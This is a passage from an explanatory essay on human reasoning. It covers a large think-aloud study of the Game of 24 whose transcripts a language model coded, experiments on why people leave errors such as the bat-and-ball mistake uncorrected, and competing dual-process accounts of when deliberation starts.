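*Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which uses the game to test language models, gives a solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13. Someone who found it after a false start might say, "Thirteen minus nine is four, so four, four and ten. Four fours are sixteen, and ten, twenty-six. No. Ten minus four is six… four sixes, twenty-four."

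| Step | Operation | Numbers before | Numbers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 4, 4, 10 |
| 2 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4, 4, 10 | 10, 16 |
| 3 | 10 + 16 = 26 | 10, 16 | 26 |
| 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 4, 10 | 4, 6 |
| 5 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4, 6 | 24 |

In a search graph, each set of available numbers, or state, is a point called a node, and each operation is a line called an edge from one node to the next. This graph has six nodes and five edges. It forks at 4, 4, 10 because the player went back there after reaching 26.

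The full graph is much larger. The player can start with any of six pairs of numbers, and can add them, multiply them, subtract either from the other or divide either by the other. That makes 36 possible first steps, followed by 18 second steps and 6 third steps:

36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888

Many of these sequences amount to the same calculation, but there are still too many to try in a few minutes, so people have to choose which ones to try. They can also work backwards from 24 by setting a subgoal. A player who says "I need four times six" now has to make a 4 and a 6.

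### Recording 640 players

Wurgaft and colleagues recruited 700 people in the United States, of whom 640 thought aloud and 60 played without being told to talk. Each person played ten games, from easy to hard, and earned $6.35 plus 10 cents for each game they solved. A game ended when the player entered a correct solution or after three minutes. Players were notified if a solution was wrong, and the game continued. Software checked the sound level every 20 seconds and prompted quiet players to talk.

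Of the 6,400 think-aloud games, 4,947 games from 541 people were usable. The researchers dropped 1,240 games (19%) because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. Some of these players may have gone quiet because they were thinking hard.

Wurgaft and colleagues believed their Game of 24 study was the largest think-aloud experiment to date. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* has since described 44,038 transcripts of people making risky choices.

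### Turning speech into graphs

Coding this many recordings by hand would have taken months, so the researchers automated the work. A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into computer code that drew the search graph. The model's instructions included ten transcripts that the researchers had coded by hand. Another program checked the graphs for errors, such as wrong sums or numbers the player no longer had, and sent faulty ones back to the model up to five times.

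To test the results, two of the researchers coded 50 games by hand. They compared graphs by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the size of the graphs:

distance = changes / (larger number of nodes + larger number of edges)

Suppose one coder draws the graph described above, and another misses the step from 10 and 16 to 26. The second graph lacks one node and one edge, so the distance is 2 / (6 + 5), or about 0.18. Identical graphs have a distance of 0.

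All seven language models the researchers tried agreed with the human coders less than the coders agreed with each other. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came fairly close. The human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code the 50 games. At that rate, the full set would take 816 hours. Claude coded the full set in under two hours for $74.

That tradeoff is reasonable for counting common operations, since occasional mistakes hardly change the totals, but riskier for rare events such as subgoals. *Using Large Language Models for Automated Coding of Self-Regulated Learning Think-Aloud* (2026) tested three models on 600 remarks by students working on mathematics and biology. Adding worked examples to the instructions made the models less accurate at recognising subgoals.

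Automated analysis also shows that transcripts can contain information that a record of people's choices lacks. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose formulas for how each of 72 people chose between gambles. When the model was given the transcripts as well as the choices, its formulas predicted further choices better on average, and the final formula was of a different kind for 69.4% of people. However, a formula can predict choices well without describing how the person thought.

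Think-aloud recordings still have to come from people. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) found that think-alouds written by a language model were wordier and more coherent than those of ten chemistry students.

### Players who talked and players who didn't

On the same problems, people who thought aloud solved 49% of games and the control group solved 53%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds compared with 117.7 (p = 0.008). As in earlier tests of reactivity, thinking aloud clearly slowed people down, while its effect on accuracy was small and uncertain.

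The lower success rate may itself come from the slowing, because a player who loses a few seconds to talking has less time to find the answer. If the average times include unsolved games, which ran for the full three minutes, we can estimate how long the solved games took:

silent: (117.7 − 0.47 × 180) / 0.53 ≈ 62 seconds

aloud: (125.1 − 0.51 × 180) / 0.49 ≈ 68 seconds

On this estimate, talking added only about six seconds to a solved game. The rest of the gap in average times arose because the talkers left more games unsolved.

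Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether talking made some problems harder relative to others, which would suggest that people were thinking differently. How often talkers solved each problem correlated at 0.79 with how often silent players did. This was not reliably lower than the correlation of 0.83 between two random groups of talkers, so talking probably left the search much the same.

The exclusions make the comparison less reliable because the researchers could drop a talker's game for lack of relevant speech but had no equivalent test for silent players. Dropping these games raised the talkers' success rate if the players weren't trying, but lowered it if they saw the answer before saying anything.

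### Why failed games contained more steps

People tried every arithmetic operation more often in games they failed than in games they solved. But failed games ran for 180 seconds, while solved games ended as soon as the player entered a correct solution, after perhaps 68 seconds on average in the think-aloud group. A player who worked at a steady pace would therefore try over two and a half times as many steps in a failed game, so the higher counts don't by themselves show that too much thinking gets in the way.

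An invented example shows how misleading the pattern can be. Suppose players try one step every ten seconds, and each step has a 5% chance of producing the solution. In three minutes they can try 18 steps, so the proportion who succeed is:

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60

Successful players take about 8 steps on average, while unsuccessful players all take 18. Failed games are longer because players who have not found a solution keep thinking. Each extra step still improves a player's chances. If the experimenter stopped the game after 90 seconds, only 37% of players would solve it.

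This is a selection effect, and it can arise without a stopping rule, because people also spend longer on problems they find hard. Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023) studied 2,640 applicants to German medical schools who took three reasoning tests and a science test with no time limit (*Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*). Faster answers were generally more accurate, but the pattern reversed for difficult questions and less able people. Tancoš, Chvojka and colleagues (2023) found that more able children took longer over their wrong answers, especially when a task's difficulty matched their ability (*Faster ≠ Smarter*). These children may have been slow because they had a real chance of solving the problem. The same doubt applies to response times on the CRT.

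Experiments that assign time limits at random avoid much of this problem. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, gave 295 students 18 of Raven's matrices with a 10-minute limit, a 20-minute limit or no limit. Slower answers tended to be less accurate under the time limits, but students with no limit scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those with 20 minutes.

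The extra minutes can't fully explain that advantage, since 20 minutes was enough for nearly everyone and the average student with that limit used only about half of it. Students under time pressure were also less accurate than unhurried students who spent the same amount of time on a question. Gonthier's results therefore show that time pressure can lower people's scores even when their slower answers tend to be less accurate than their faster ones, but they don't show how much an extra minute raises scores.

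Another remedy is to analyse how the chance of a solution changes over time. *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* does this with survival analysis, which treats people who reach the deadline as not having solved the problem yet. Researchers could use it in the Game of 24 to compare players who were still searching after one minute, and test whether those who had tried more steps by then were more likely to solve the problem in the next minute.

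### What people tried and what they missed

Players used addition most, followed closely by multiplication and subtraction, with division far behind. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the players with a program that chose legal steps at random, and found that the players' steps resembled one another much more than the program's did, especially in sequences of two or three. These shared habits save time when they lead towards 24, but they leave parts of the graph unexplored.

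Players rarely set subgoals. They set at least one in 445 games (9.0%), and 58% of players never set any. Most subgoals were pairs of numbers that multiply to 24, perhaps because only four pairs of whole numbers do (1 and 24, 2 and 12, 3 and 8, 4 and 6), while many more add up to 24.

People solved 65% of the games in which they set one subgoal, 53% of those with none, and 47% of those with more than one. The last two rates were not reliably different. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that working backwards can help, and that players who set several subgoals may have been struggling after the first one failed. Someone may say "four times six" only after seeing how to make both numbers, so a single subgoal is ambiguous evidence of working backwards. The results weakened or disappeared when two other language models drew the graphs, though those models made more errors than Claude.

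*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) later compared successful and unsuccessful thinking on less mathematical problems, including one about a friend who is slow to answer texts. A language model coded 1,346 recordings of people working on 30 problems. Recordings that led to correct answers were more coherent and contained more step-by-step reasoning and more checking. In those that led to wrong answers, a larger share of people's remarks was about managing and judging their own thinking (25% compared with 17%), and some people said they weren't good at this type of problem. Such a remark may be a sign that someone is already stuck, rather than a cause of the error. The kind of problem may also matter, since people reasoned less step by step on the open-ended ones.

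The clearest difference in the Game of 24 concerned division. For example, the only way to make 24 from 1, 5, 5 and 5 uses a fraction:

5 × (5 − 1/5) = 25 − 1 = 24

The experiment included 29 problems that players could solve only by dividing. They solved 20% of these, compared with 59% of the others. Of the people who failed a problem that needed division, 47% never tried it, judging by the recordings. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that failing to consider the right operation is a main cause of failure. It can't be the only cause, because the other 53% tried division and still failed.

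The selection effect can't explain why so many people never tried division, because they had the most time to try it in the games they failed. They could not have solved these problems with another minute of adding, subtracting and multiplying, but a hint to try division might have helped.

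## What makes people correct their errors

People leave errors uncorrected because they don't notice them, because they notice but don't think the answer is worth more effort, or because they haven't thought of the right method. Experimenters can test these explanations by telling people that they are wrong, paying them to do better, or explaining how to solve the problem. Assigning these treatments at random avoids the selection effects that make response times hard to interpret.

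### Warnings and hints

In *The formation and revision of intuitions*, Meyer and Frederick (2023) tried many ways to get people to give up the intuitive but wrong answer of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. According to Byrd's blog post *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, they ran 59 studies with more than 70,000 people. Nearly half of the online participants kept their answer of 10 cents even after the researchers told them it was wrong.

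Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes two stronger hints that Meyer and Frederick gave people. In their version of the problem, the bat and ball cost $110 in total, and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. With one hint, they asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, and most still answered $10. With the other, they told people that the answer was $5 and asked them to type the number 5, and 23% still got it wrong.

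These 23% only had to copy a number, so they can't have failed because they didn't know how to solve the problem. Some may not have read the instruction, and others may have thought it was a trick. The economist who wrote the post would have liked to see a version that paid for right answers, in case some people were joking, but doubts that joking explains the results. If some people didn't read the instruction, some of those who ignored the weaker hints probably didn't read them either, so fewer people may have thought again and still chosen 10 cents than it appears.

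Meyer and Frederick call people who solve the problem on the first attempt "reflective", those who need to hear that 10 is wrong "careless", and those who fail even then "hopeless". The careless group seems to have needed only to notice the error. They describe the hopeless group as "unable or unwilling" to work out the answer, which could mean that these people lacked the knowledge or that they didn't make the effort.

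Another of their experiments shows why people may not notice the error by themselves. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* reports that the researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. Another group worked out the prices from the usual problem, and most of them got the same two numbers. The researchers then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the prices said they did, but three-quarters of those who had calculated the same prices said yes.

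People who produce the wrong prices may be worse at arithmetic, but this can't explain the whole gap. If two-thirds of people would answer $10, and three-quarters of those can't reliably subtract 10 from 100, then about half of the group that was given the prices should have made the mistake too. More likely, people who had just read that the bat cost $100 more repeated this as a fact about their own prices. People can therefore check an answer and still miss the error, because they assume what they are supposed to be testing.

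### Paying for corrections and making them costly

Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, tested whether people correct errors when they have a reason to make the effort. In five experiments with 5,908 people in total, participants answered CRT-style questions and then unexpectedly got a second chance at them. The researchers varied the conditions only in the second round and measured how many wrong first answers participants corrected.

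1. **Hints and payment.** People answered ten open questions with no time limit. In the second round, some saw a hint, such as that "Nunu" was not the name of Mary's father's fifth daughter. Some could earn 10 pence for each right answer, and some had both the hint and the payment.
2. **Explanations and a cost.** People chose between the lure and the right answer on eight questions. In the second round, half of them saw the right answer with a full explanation. Half also had to sort ten words by their letters and vowels every time they changed an answer.
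3. **A cost and payment.** Everyone saw the explanations. Some had to do the sorting task for each change, and some of these people also earned 20 pence for each correction.
4. **Competing tasks.** People had about ten seconds for each first answer. They then had 40 seconds to retry a question they had got wrong and also count the letter A in a grid of 100 letters. Some could earn 40 pence for answering the question, others 40 pence for counting correctly, and a third group nothing extra.
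5. **A choice of how long to think.** People had 15 seconds to answer one question. Those who failed could skip it or choose up to a minute for another attempt, and some could earn 30 pence for getting it right.

| Experiment | What changed | Errors corrected without the change | Errors corrected with it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hint that the lure was wrong | 13% | 23% | 0.22 |
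| 1 | Payment for right answers | 13% | 16% | 0.07 |
| 2 | An explanation of the right answer | 21% | 95% | 1.34 |
| 2 | A sorting task, with the explanation | 95% | 85% | 0.18 |
| 3 | A sorting task, with the explanation | 95% | 84% | 0.22 |
| 3 | Payment on top of the sorting task | 84% | 94% | 0.19 |
| 4 | Payment for reasoning instead of counting | 31% | 39% | 0.13 |
| 5 | Payment for a right answer | 49.5% | 72.6% | 0.23 |

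The effect sizes are Cohen's f, except the last, which is Cramér's V and is on nearly the same scale here. For two groups of equal size, Cohen's f is half the difference between their averages, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.4 large. In the first two experiments, the effect sizes cover all four groups, while the percentages compare only two.

The second and third experiments mainly measure whether people decide to correct an error, because someone who has just read why the answer is "Mary" can choose it without working anything out. After reading the explanation, people left about one error in twenty uncorrected. The sorting task raised this to about three in twenty, and offering twenty pence lowered it almost to one in twenty again.

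In the other experiments, people also had to find the right answer. The fifth distinguishes choosing to try again from succeeding. Of the 223 people who failed at first, 95% chose to try again, but only about half of those without a bonus succeeded. The bonus raised the average time people set aside from 26 to 32 seconds, and nearly three-quarters of those with a bonus succeeded. Because the experiment used only one question and about a hundred people in each group, the true gain in the success rate could be as small as 10 percentage points.

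The results of the fourth and fifth experiments are hard to interpret because people could have corrected their answers by guessing. They knew that their first answer had been wrong, and the questions had four options, so a random pick from the other three would be right a third of the time. The correction rates in the fourth experiment, from 31% to 39%, are close to that. Payment still seems to have had some effect, but the rates are poor evidence that people reasoned their way to the right answer. Payment had a larger effect on counting, where extra effort leads more reliably to a right answer because everyone knows the method. Counting accuracy was 53% among people paid to count and 30% among those paid to reason.

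In the first experiment, people who had both the hint and the payment corrected only 27% of their errors. One reason is that about a third of the wrong answers weren't the lure, so the hint didn't rule them out. People without a hint didn't seem to suspect their errors much. They corrected few of them, and after a second look they were about 7 points more confident in the answers they had first got wrong.

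The second experiment also asked people why they had left errors uncorrected. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had received no explanation strongly agreed that their answer had not been wrong (about 6.2) and mostly disagreed that correcting it would have taken too much time or effort (below 2). Those who had read the explanation and faced the sorting task gave time (4.2) and mental effort (3.5) as their main reasons. People's explanations of their own behaviour are not always reliable, but these fit the differences between the conditions. They suggest that effort matters mostly after people know about an error, and that without feedback people leave errors uncorrected mainly because they don't notice them.

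### When leaving an error alone makes sense

Sirota and colleagues explain their results with a formula that Shenhav and colleagues developed to describe how people allocate mental effort. In a simple form, it is:

value of trying = p × v − c

Here p is the chance of reaching the right answer, v is what the right answer is worth to the person, and c is the effort it takes to try. The full version multiplies the chance of each possible outcome by its value and adds up the results.

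This version assumes that the person knows they have made an error. For someone who is merely unsure, the expected gain also depends on q, how likely they think it is that they are wrong:

value of trying = q × p × v − c

We can base a realistic example on the third experiment. In an earlier trial, the sorting task took a median of 1.3 minutes. That time is worth about 11 pence at £5 an hour, the minimum rate on the website where the researchers recruited participants. If someone values being right at 5 pence, a 20-pence bonus makes a right answer worth 25 pence to them.

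| Situation | q | p | v | c | Value of trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer, no bonus | 1 | 1 | 5p | 11p | −6p |
| Knows the right answer, bonus | 1 | 1 | 25p | 11p | +14p |
| Knows about the error but has a 30% chance of solving the problem, bonus | 1 | 0.3 | 25p | 11p | −3.5p |
| Could easily find the answer but feels 95% sure of the lure, bonus | 0.05 | 1 | 25p | 11p | −9.75p |

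The bonus makes correcting an error worthwhile for people who already know the right answer, but not for people who would probably fail to find it or who feel almost certain that their first answer is right.

Sirota and colleagues call people "rationally irrational" when they leave an error because correcting it would take more effort than it is worth. Leaving it serves their goals, even though the answer breaks the rules of good reasoning. This explanation is plausible for a riddle about Mary's father, where nothing depends on the answer, and it is a useful correction to the assumption that people always fix the errors they detect.

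The experiments don't show that people do this calculation well, though. Nobody measured how much each participant valued a right answer and then checked whether those who left errors had the least to gain. Almost any theory in which people like money and dislike extra work would predict that payment raises the correction rate and extra work lowers it. In the experiments where extra work had the clearest effect, that work was a separate sorting task, so it may not represent the effort of reasoning itself.

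Most people also put some value on being right. In a separate check with 401 people, only 21% chose an option that required the sorting task when nothing else depended on their choice. When that option was also the right answer to a reasoning problem, 68% chose it.

The argument is weakest for people who don't know that they are wrong. It may be reasonable for someone who feels 95% sure that the answer is 10 cents to move on, but a quick subtraction would show that this confidence is misplaced. Whether they should have checked depends on how much an error would matter. Misreading a riddle does no harm, but the same kind of mistake when comparing two loans may lead to higher payments every month.

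The formula may also help explain rationalisation. Sirota and colleagues speculate that someone who tries and fails to correct an answer may lower their estimate of p and then start justifying the answer they have. They did not test this idea.

### Asking people to slow down

If people make errors only because they rush, telling them to take their time should help. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) compared several ways of making people reflect. The 1,748 participants answered Thomson and Oppenheimer's four trick questions, including the one about the race. One control group only answered the questions, and another first described an object in four sentences. The table compares the other groups with this second control group.

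| Task | Improvement in score (standard deviations) | Average time on the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Describe an object (control) | – | 77 s |
| Think for at least 20 seconds about each question | None detected | 91 s |
| Describe a time when careful reasoning paid off | None detected | 72 s |
| Justify each answer in writing | 0.40 | 250 s |
| Debiasing training | 0.45 | 82 s |
| Debiasing training and justification | 0.47 | 221 s |

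The failure of the 20-second rule is less informative than it looks because the control group already spent about 19 seconds on each question, so the rule required hardly any extra time. The website also didn't enforce the rule, and 45% of the people given it answered at least one question early. Those who waited every time scored higher than those who didn't (2.70 compared with 2.02 out of 4), but this may be because careful people are more likely to follow instructions. The problem with the task of describing a past success was that 21% of the people who started it dropped out.

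Justifying answers worked much better, although people in the selection task readily justified wrong choices. This may be because Isler and colleagues had people submit the answer and the reason together, so someone who had typed "first" and was struggling to explain it could still change it to "second". The questions also have short, decisive explanations, so looking for a reason is likely to turn up the right one. Isler and colleagues cite other studies in which asking for justifications made decisions worse, especially where people had a motive to reach a particular conclusion.

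The training consisted of three questions, with explanations of the biases behind them: how many animals Moses took on the ark, whether a man in a group of 5 engineers and 995 lawyers is more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer, and whether sharks or horses kill more people. People then summarised what they had learned, and the researchers told them to rely on reflection in the next task. They improved while taking only about 5 seconds longer than the control group over the four test questions.

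The training probably taught people to expect trick questions and read carefully, which would make errors easier to notice. It probably didn't teach them a method they lacked, since knowing about base rates or deaths from horses doesn't help anyone work out their place in a race. Isler and colleagues accept that the training may have improved test-taking rather than reflection in general.

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, point out that many earlier experiments compared people who had to think fast with people who had to think slowly, without including a group that worked at its own pace. If the slow group did better, researchers couldn't tell whether slowing down had helped or hurrying had hurt.

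To find out which, they gave 1,706 people problems that test six biases in statistical reasoning, with prompts to think fast, prompts to think slowly, both kinds of prompt, payment for accuracy, or none of these. Prompts to think fast clearly lowered accuracy, while the evidence that prompts to think slowly raised it slightly was equivocal. Payment raised accuracy slightly. In the CUHK Business School article, Meyer likewise says that time pressure greatly reduces the number of people who solve the bat-and-ball problem but that encouraging them to take longer has little effect. People seem to need some time to think, but most already take it when nobody hurries them.

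Lawson and colleagues also tested whether people could use the rule that each problem required. In one problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. At least a day earlier, the same people had answered a version without a lure. They ranked how likely it was that Sally's car had Bluetooth speakers, that it was green, and that both were true.

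Someone who gets the problem about Sally's car wrong probably can't apply the rule, and thinking longer about the Linda problem may only mean thinking longer about Linda's personality. Knowledge of the right rule helped explain who solved the problems, even after the researchers accounted for other differences between people. But they measured this knowledge rather than teaching it, so their results don't show how much teaching would help.

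Lawson and colleagues also describe an experiment in Nairobi by Enke and colleagues, who offered people the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. People spent much longer on the problems, but their success rate hardly changed on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the CRT, it rose from about 35% to 48%. Lawson and colleagues suggest that most people know the arithmetic needed for at least one CRT question, but not the rules that the other tasks require.

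### Explaining the problem

Meyer gives a financial example of an error that is much harder to correct than to notice. Someone borrows $100 and repays $10 a month for a year, or $120 in total. The annual interest rate looks like 20%, but the borrower has the full $100 for only a month, so the true rate must be higher. To find it, one has to solve for the monthly rate r that makes the twelve payments worth $100 today:

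100 = 10/(1 + r) + 10/(1 + r)² + … + 10/(1 + r)¹²

The answer is about 2.9% a month, which compounds to 41.3% a year. Most people would not learn how to calculate this from a warning that 20% is wrong.

The bat-and-ball problem is easier, and a short explanation helps many people solve it. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) showed people that if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. They then gave the correct prices and showed, without using an equation, that these add up to $1.10. Of the 104 people in a first test, 21% solved the original problem, and 68% solved a similar one after reading the explanation.

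This could have happened because people became better at correcting the lure, or because the right answer now came to mind first. To find out which, the researchers used the two-response design, and people had to give their first answer within eight seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses. In the second main study, 47 people worked through three practice problems with explanations, and 43 did the same problems without explanations.

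| Right answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, with explanations | 8% | 54% |
| Final answer, with explanations | 15% | 63% |
| First answer, without explanations | 5% | 11% |
| Final answer, without explanations | 6% | 12% |

In the formula for final accuracy in the two-response design, the training mainly raised a, the proportion of first answers that are right. Before the training, people in the trained group gave a wrong first answer in about 92% of trials and corrected 7% of these errors. Afterwards, they gave a wrong first answer in 46% of trials and corrected 21% of these errors.

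This is why training can make later deliberation less necessary. Someone who thinks of 5 cents first doesn't have to notice an error, decide it is worth correcting, or search for a better answer, so a tight deadline reduces their accuracy less. They deliberated earlier, during training, when they had unlimited time to read the explanations. Boissin and colleagues also found that many people first showed their understanding by correcting a wrong answer, and only later got the problems right immediately.

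Meyer doubts that practised solvers' quick answers are intuitive. Whether they are matters less in practice, because either way these solvers no longer start from the tempting wrong answer.

A simpler possibility is that people had only learned to halve whatever number came to mind. To test this, the researchers added problems where halving gives the wrong answer. In one, a bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls together. The lure is 60 cents and half of that is 30, but one ball costs 15 cents. The trained group's final answers to such problems improved from 15% to 42% correct, and the control group's from 6% to 14%. This suggests that at least some of the trained group had learned more than halving, although they did much better on the ordinary problems, with 63% correct.

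The benefit was specific to this kind of problem. On questions like those about widgets and runners, the trained group improved no more than the control group. That contrasts with Isler and colleagues' training, which used varied questions and told people to expect biases. Solving one kind of problem and watching for biases may be separate skills, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

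Much of the improvement also lasted. Of the 47 trained people, 34 returned two months later, and 40% of their first answers were right before any further training. That was down from 58% just after the first session, but far above the 6% they had started with.

Boissin and colleagues argue that five minutes is too short to teach algebra, so people must already have had the mindware and only needed a reminder of how to use it. This is convincing for those who improved, but about a third of the trained group still gave almost only wrong answers. Trained people who still gave a wrong first answer had at least become less sure of it. Their confidence was about 30 points lower than on similar problems without a lure, compared with 5 points lower before the training. The effect wasn't reliable in the earlier of the two studies, but it suggests that some people had learned to distrust the lure without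 learning how to find the correct answer.

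## Competing accounts of when deliberation starts and what it does

Boissin and colleagues' training seems to have led some people to distrust the answer of 10 cents without knowing what to replace it with. The basic default-interventionist account allows for such people but doesn't explain what makes deliberation intervene, and theorists have proposed several explanations.

### Detection, override and mindware

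Stanovich (2018), in *Miserliness in human cognition*, developed the account by distinguishing detection, override and mindware. For the bat-and-ball problem, the sequence would be:

1. The intuitive answer, 10 cents, comes to mind.
2. The person detects that it may be wrong. For this they need some mindware that disagrees with it, such as knowing that the prices must differ by a full dollar.
3. The person overrides the answer by holding it back and using their mindware to find a better one.

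Someone who has never understood the condition that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball lacks the mindware to detect a conflict with the intuitive answer. Someone who understands the condition but doesn't think of it fails at detection, and someone who feels a doubt but gives up fails at override. Trying harder could help with detection or override but not with missing mindware, so it would be unfair to call a person who lacks it a cognitive miser.

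The account can also explain why so many first answers in two-response experiments are right, by assuming that the mindware has become automatic. But that assumption makes the account harder to test, because its defenders could attribute any right first answer to practice. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring knowledge separately, as Burič and Konrádová did, though they found only a weak link between that knowledge and first answers.

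### Starting both processes together

In the 1990s, Epstein and Sloman put forward parallel accounts, in which deliberation doesn't wait for intuition to finish:

1. Intuition and deliberation both start as soon as the person meets the problem.
2. Intuition usually finishes first, and the person may answer straight away.
3. If the person waits, deliberation also produces an answer, and they can compare the two.
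4. If the answers differ, the person thinks further to choose between them.

In these accounts, deliberation needs no trigger, and errors are common because the quicker process usually produces an answer first. De Neys objects that this gives up the main benefit of intuition. If intuition takes one second and deliberation takes ten, people must either wait ten seconds every time or answer without knowing whether deliberation would have disagreed. Constant deliberation would also be wasteful, since an educated adult doesn't need it to find half of $100.

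A defender of these accounts could reply that partial deliberation is enough to reveal a conflict. De Neys answers that if a little deliberation is enough to produce the right answer, then producing it can't be as demanding as these accounts assume. This doesn't quite follow, because checking an answer is often easier than finding a better one. A person may notice that 10 cents and a dollar are not a dollar apart without knowing the right price.

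### Three stages and two kinds of deliberation

Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), in *What makes us think?*, argued that both kinds of account share a weakness. Both usually treat monitoring for conflict as deliberate, so deliberation in effect has to start itself. Their alternative has three stages:

1. The problem brings one or more intuitive answers to mind, some faster and more easily than others.
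2. The person either detects a conflict between these answers or fails to.
3. If they detect no conflict, they accept the fastest answer with little further thought. If they do detect one, they deliberate, either to rationalise the fastest answer or to override it.

Pennycook and colleagues use "decoupling" to mean overriding an intuitive answer. Evans and Stanovich use the word more broadly, to mean keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs. One of Pennycook and colleagues' base-rate problems might describe a kind person from a group of 995 politicians and 5 nannies. Someone who rationalises the answer "nanny" might think about how kind nannies have to be, while someone who decouples sets the stereotype aside because there are so few nannies.

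To measure small delays, Pennycook and colleagues reduced each person's description to a single word and gave University of Waterloo students 132 problems each. In half of these, the word and the group sizes pointed to the same answer. In the first experiment, students took an average of 0.70 seconds on these easy problems. When the word and the group sizes conflicted, they took an average of 1.10 seconds to choose the stereotype and 1.26 seconds to choose the larger group. The researchers interpreted the delay before choosing the stereotype as a sign that students had detected the conflict and then, presumably, rationalised, and the delay before choosing the larger group as a sign of decoupling.

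If these delays have different causes, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. The second experiment, with 60 students, varied the group sizes. The fourth, with 88, varied whether students saw the description or the group sizes last. The table shows how much longer students took than they did on the easy problems.

| Experiment | What the students saw | Extra time to choose the stereotype | Extra time to choose the larger group |
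|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Groups of about 995 and 5 | 0.60 s | 0.72 s |
| 2 | Groups of about 700 and 300 | 0.12 s | 0.69 s |
| 4 | Group sizes last | 0.62 s | 0.60 s |
| 4 | Description last | 0.28 s | 0.99 s |

Making the groups less unequal shortened one delay and barely changed the other. Changing the order moved the delays in opposite directions, although most of the separate comparisons weren't reliable on their own. These results are fairly good evidence that the delays have different causes. They are weaker evidence about what students were doing, because someone who takes half a second longer to choose the stereotype may be rationalising, weighing the two answers or just hesitating.

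The 700 and 300 groups raise another problem, because there the stereotype may be the right answer. Suppose that 60% of nannies and 20% of politicians are kind, and that the study has 300 nannies and 700 politicians:

kind nannies: 300 × 0.60 = 180

kind politicians: 700 × 0.20 = 140

A kind person in this study is more likely to be a nanny. Students who chose "nanny" with hardly any delay may therefore have had no error to detect.

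Pennycook and colleagues also looked for students who never noticed the conflict. In the first experiment, 10 of 58 students were no slower to choose the stereotype than to answer the easy problems. They chose the larger group on only 6% of the conflict problems, about as often as they gave wrong answers to the easy ones (5%). The researchers concluded that these students were biased partly because they failed to detect the conflict, but acknowledged Evans's alternative explanation that people who lean strongly towards one kind of answer may simply give it faster.

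### Exclusivity and the switch

De Neys makes two criticisms of traditional dual-process theories. The first concerns exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain answers. For example, suppose you win a prize if you draw a red marble, and you can draw from a small tray with 1 red marble out of 10 or a large tray with 9 out of 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% compared with 9%, but many people prefer the large one because it has more red marbles. On an exclusive theory, intuition suggests the large tray and only deliberation can suggest the small one.

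De Neys argues against exclusivity mainly by pointing to the correct first answers people give in two-response experiments. He also cites Lawson and colleagues' experiment, in which hindering deliberation reduced accuracy on a range of problems only from about 62% to 52%. If only deliberation produced correct answers, accuracy should have fallen further.

He concedes that this evidence can never be conclusive, because dual-process theories don't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. His second criticism, about the switch from intuition to deliberation, therefore doesn't depend on these experiments.

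People sometimes deliberate because someone tells them their intuition is wrong or because no answer comes to mind. Otherwise, they need some way to tell for themselves when to deliberate. Many theorists have supposed that deliberation monitors intuitive answers and intervenes when it detects a conflict. But if only deliberation can produce "5 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, a person must already have deliberated to discover that "10 cents" conflicts with it, so that conflict cannot prompt them to start.

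Adding a third system to compare the answers doesn't explain what starts deliberation, because that system would also have to wait for deliberation to produce the second answer. De Neys considers one exclusive theory coherent, in which people never switch to deliberation by themselves once they have an intuitive answer. But that theory can't explain why some people do correct themselves. He concludes that intuition must be able to suggest both answers, so that a conflict between them can start deliberation.

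This argument shows that a theory needs some trigger that isn't itself deliberate, but not that the trigger has to be an intuition of the right answer. A person might start to deliberate because 10 cents came to mind unusually slowly, or because the question looked like a trick. In De Neys's own model, a single weak intuition can start deliberation without any competitor. He would presumably reply that such triggers are unreliable because they would often miss a lure that feels right, which may be true, but people often do miss such lures.

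### Intuitions that compete

De Neys builds his own model on these criticisms:

1. The problem brings intuitive answers to mind, each with a strength between 0 and 1 that can rise and fall. Strength depends mainly on how well practice has tied the answer to features of the problem.
2. An automatic process compares the strengths. The closer they are, the more uncertain the person feels.
3. If uncertainty passes a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. They may suppress an answer, calculate a new one or look for reasons.
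4. Deliberation changes the strengths, and therefore the uncertainty. When uncertainty falls below the threshold, deliberation stops.

In its simplest form, uncertainty is:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

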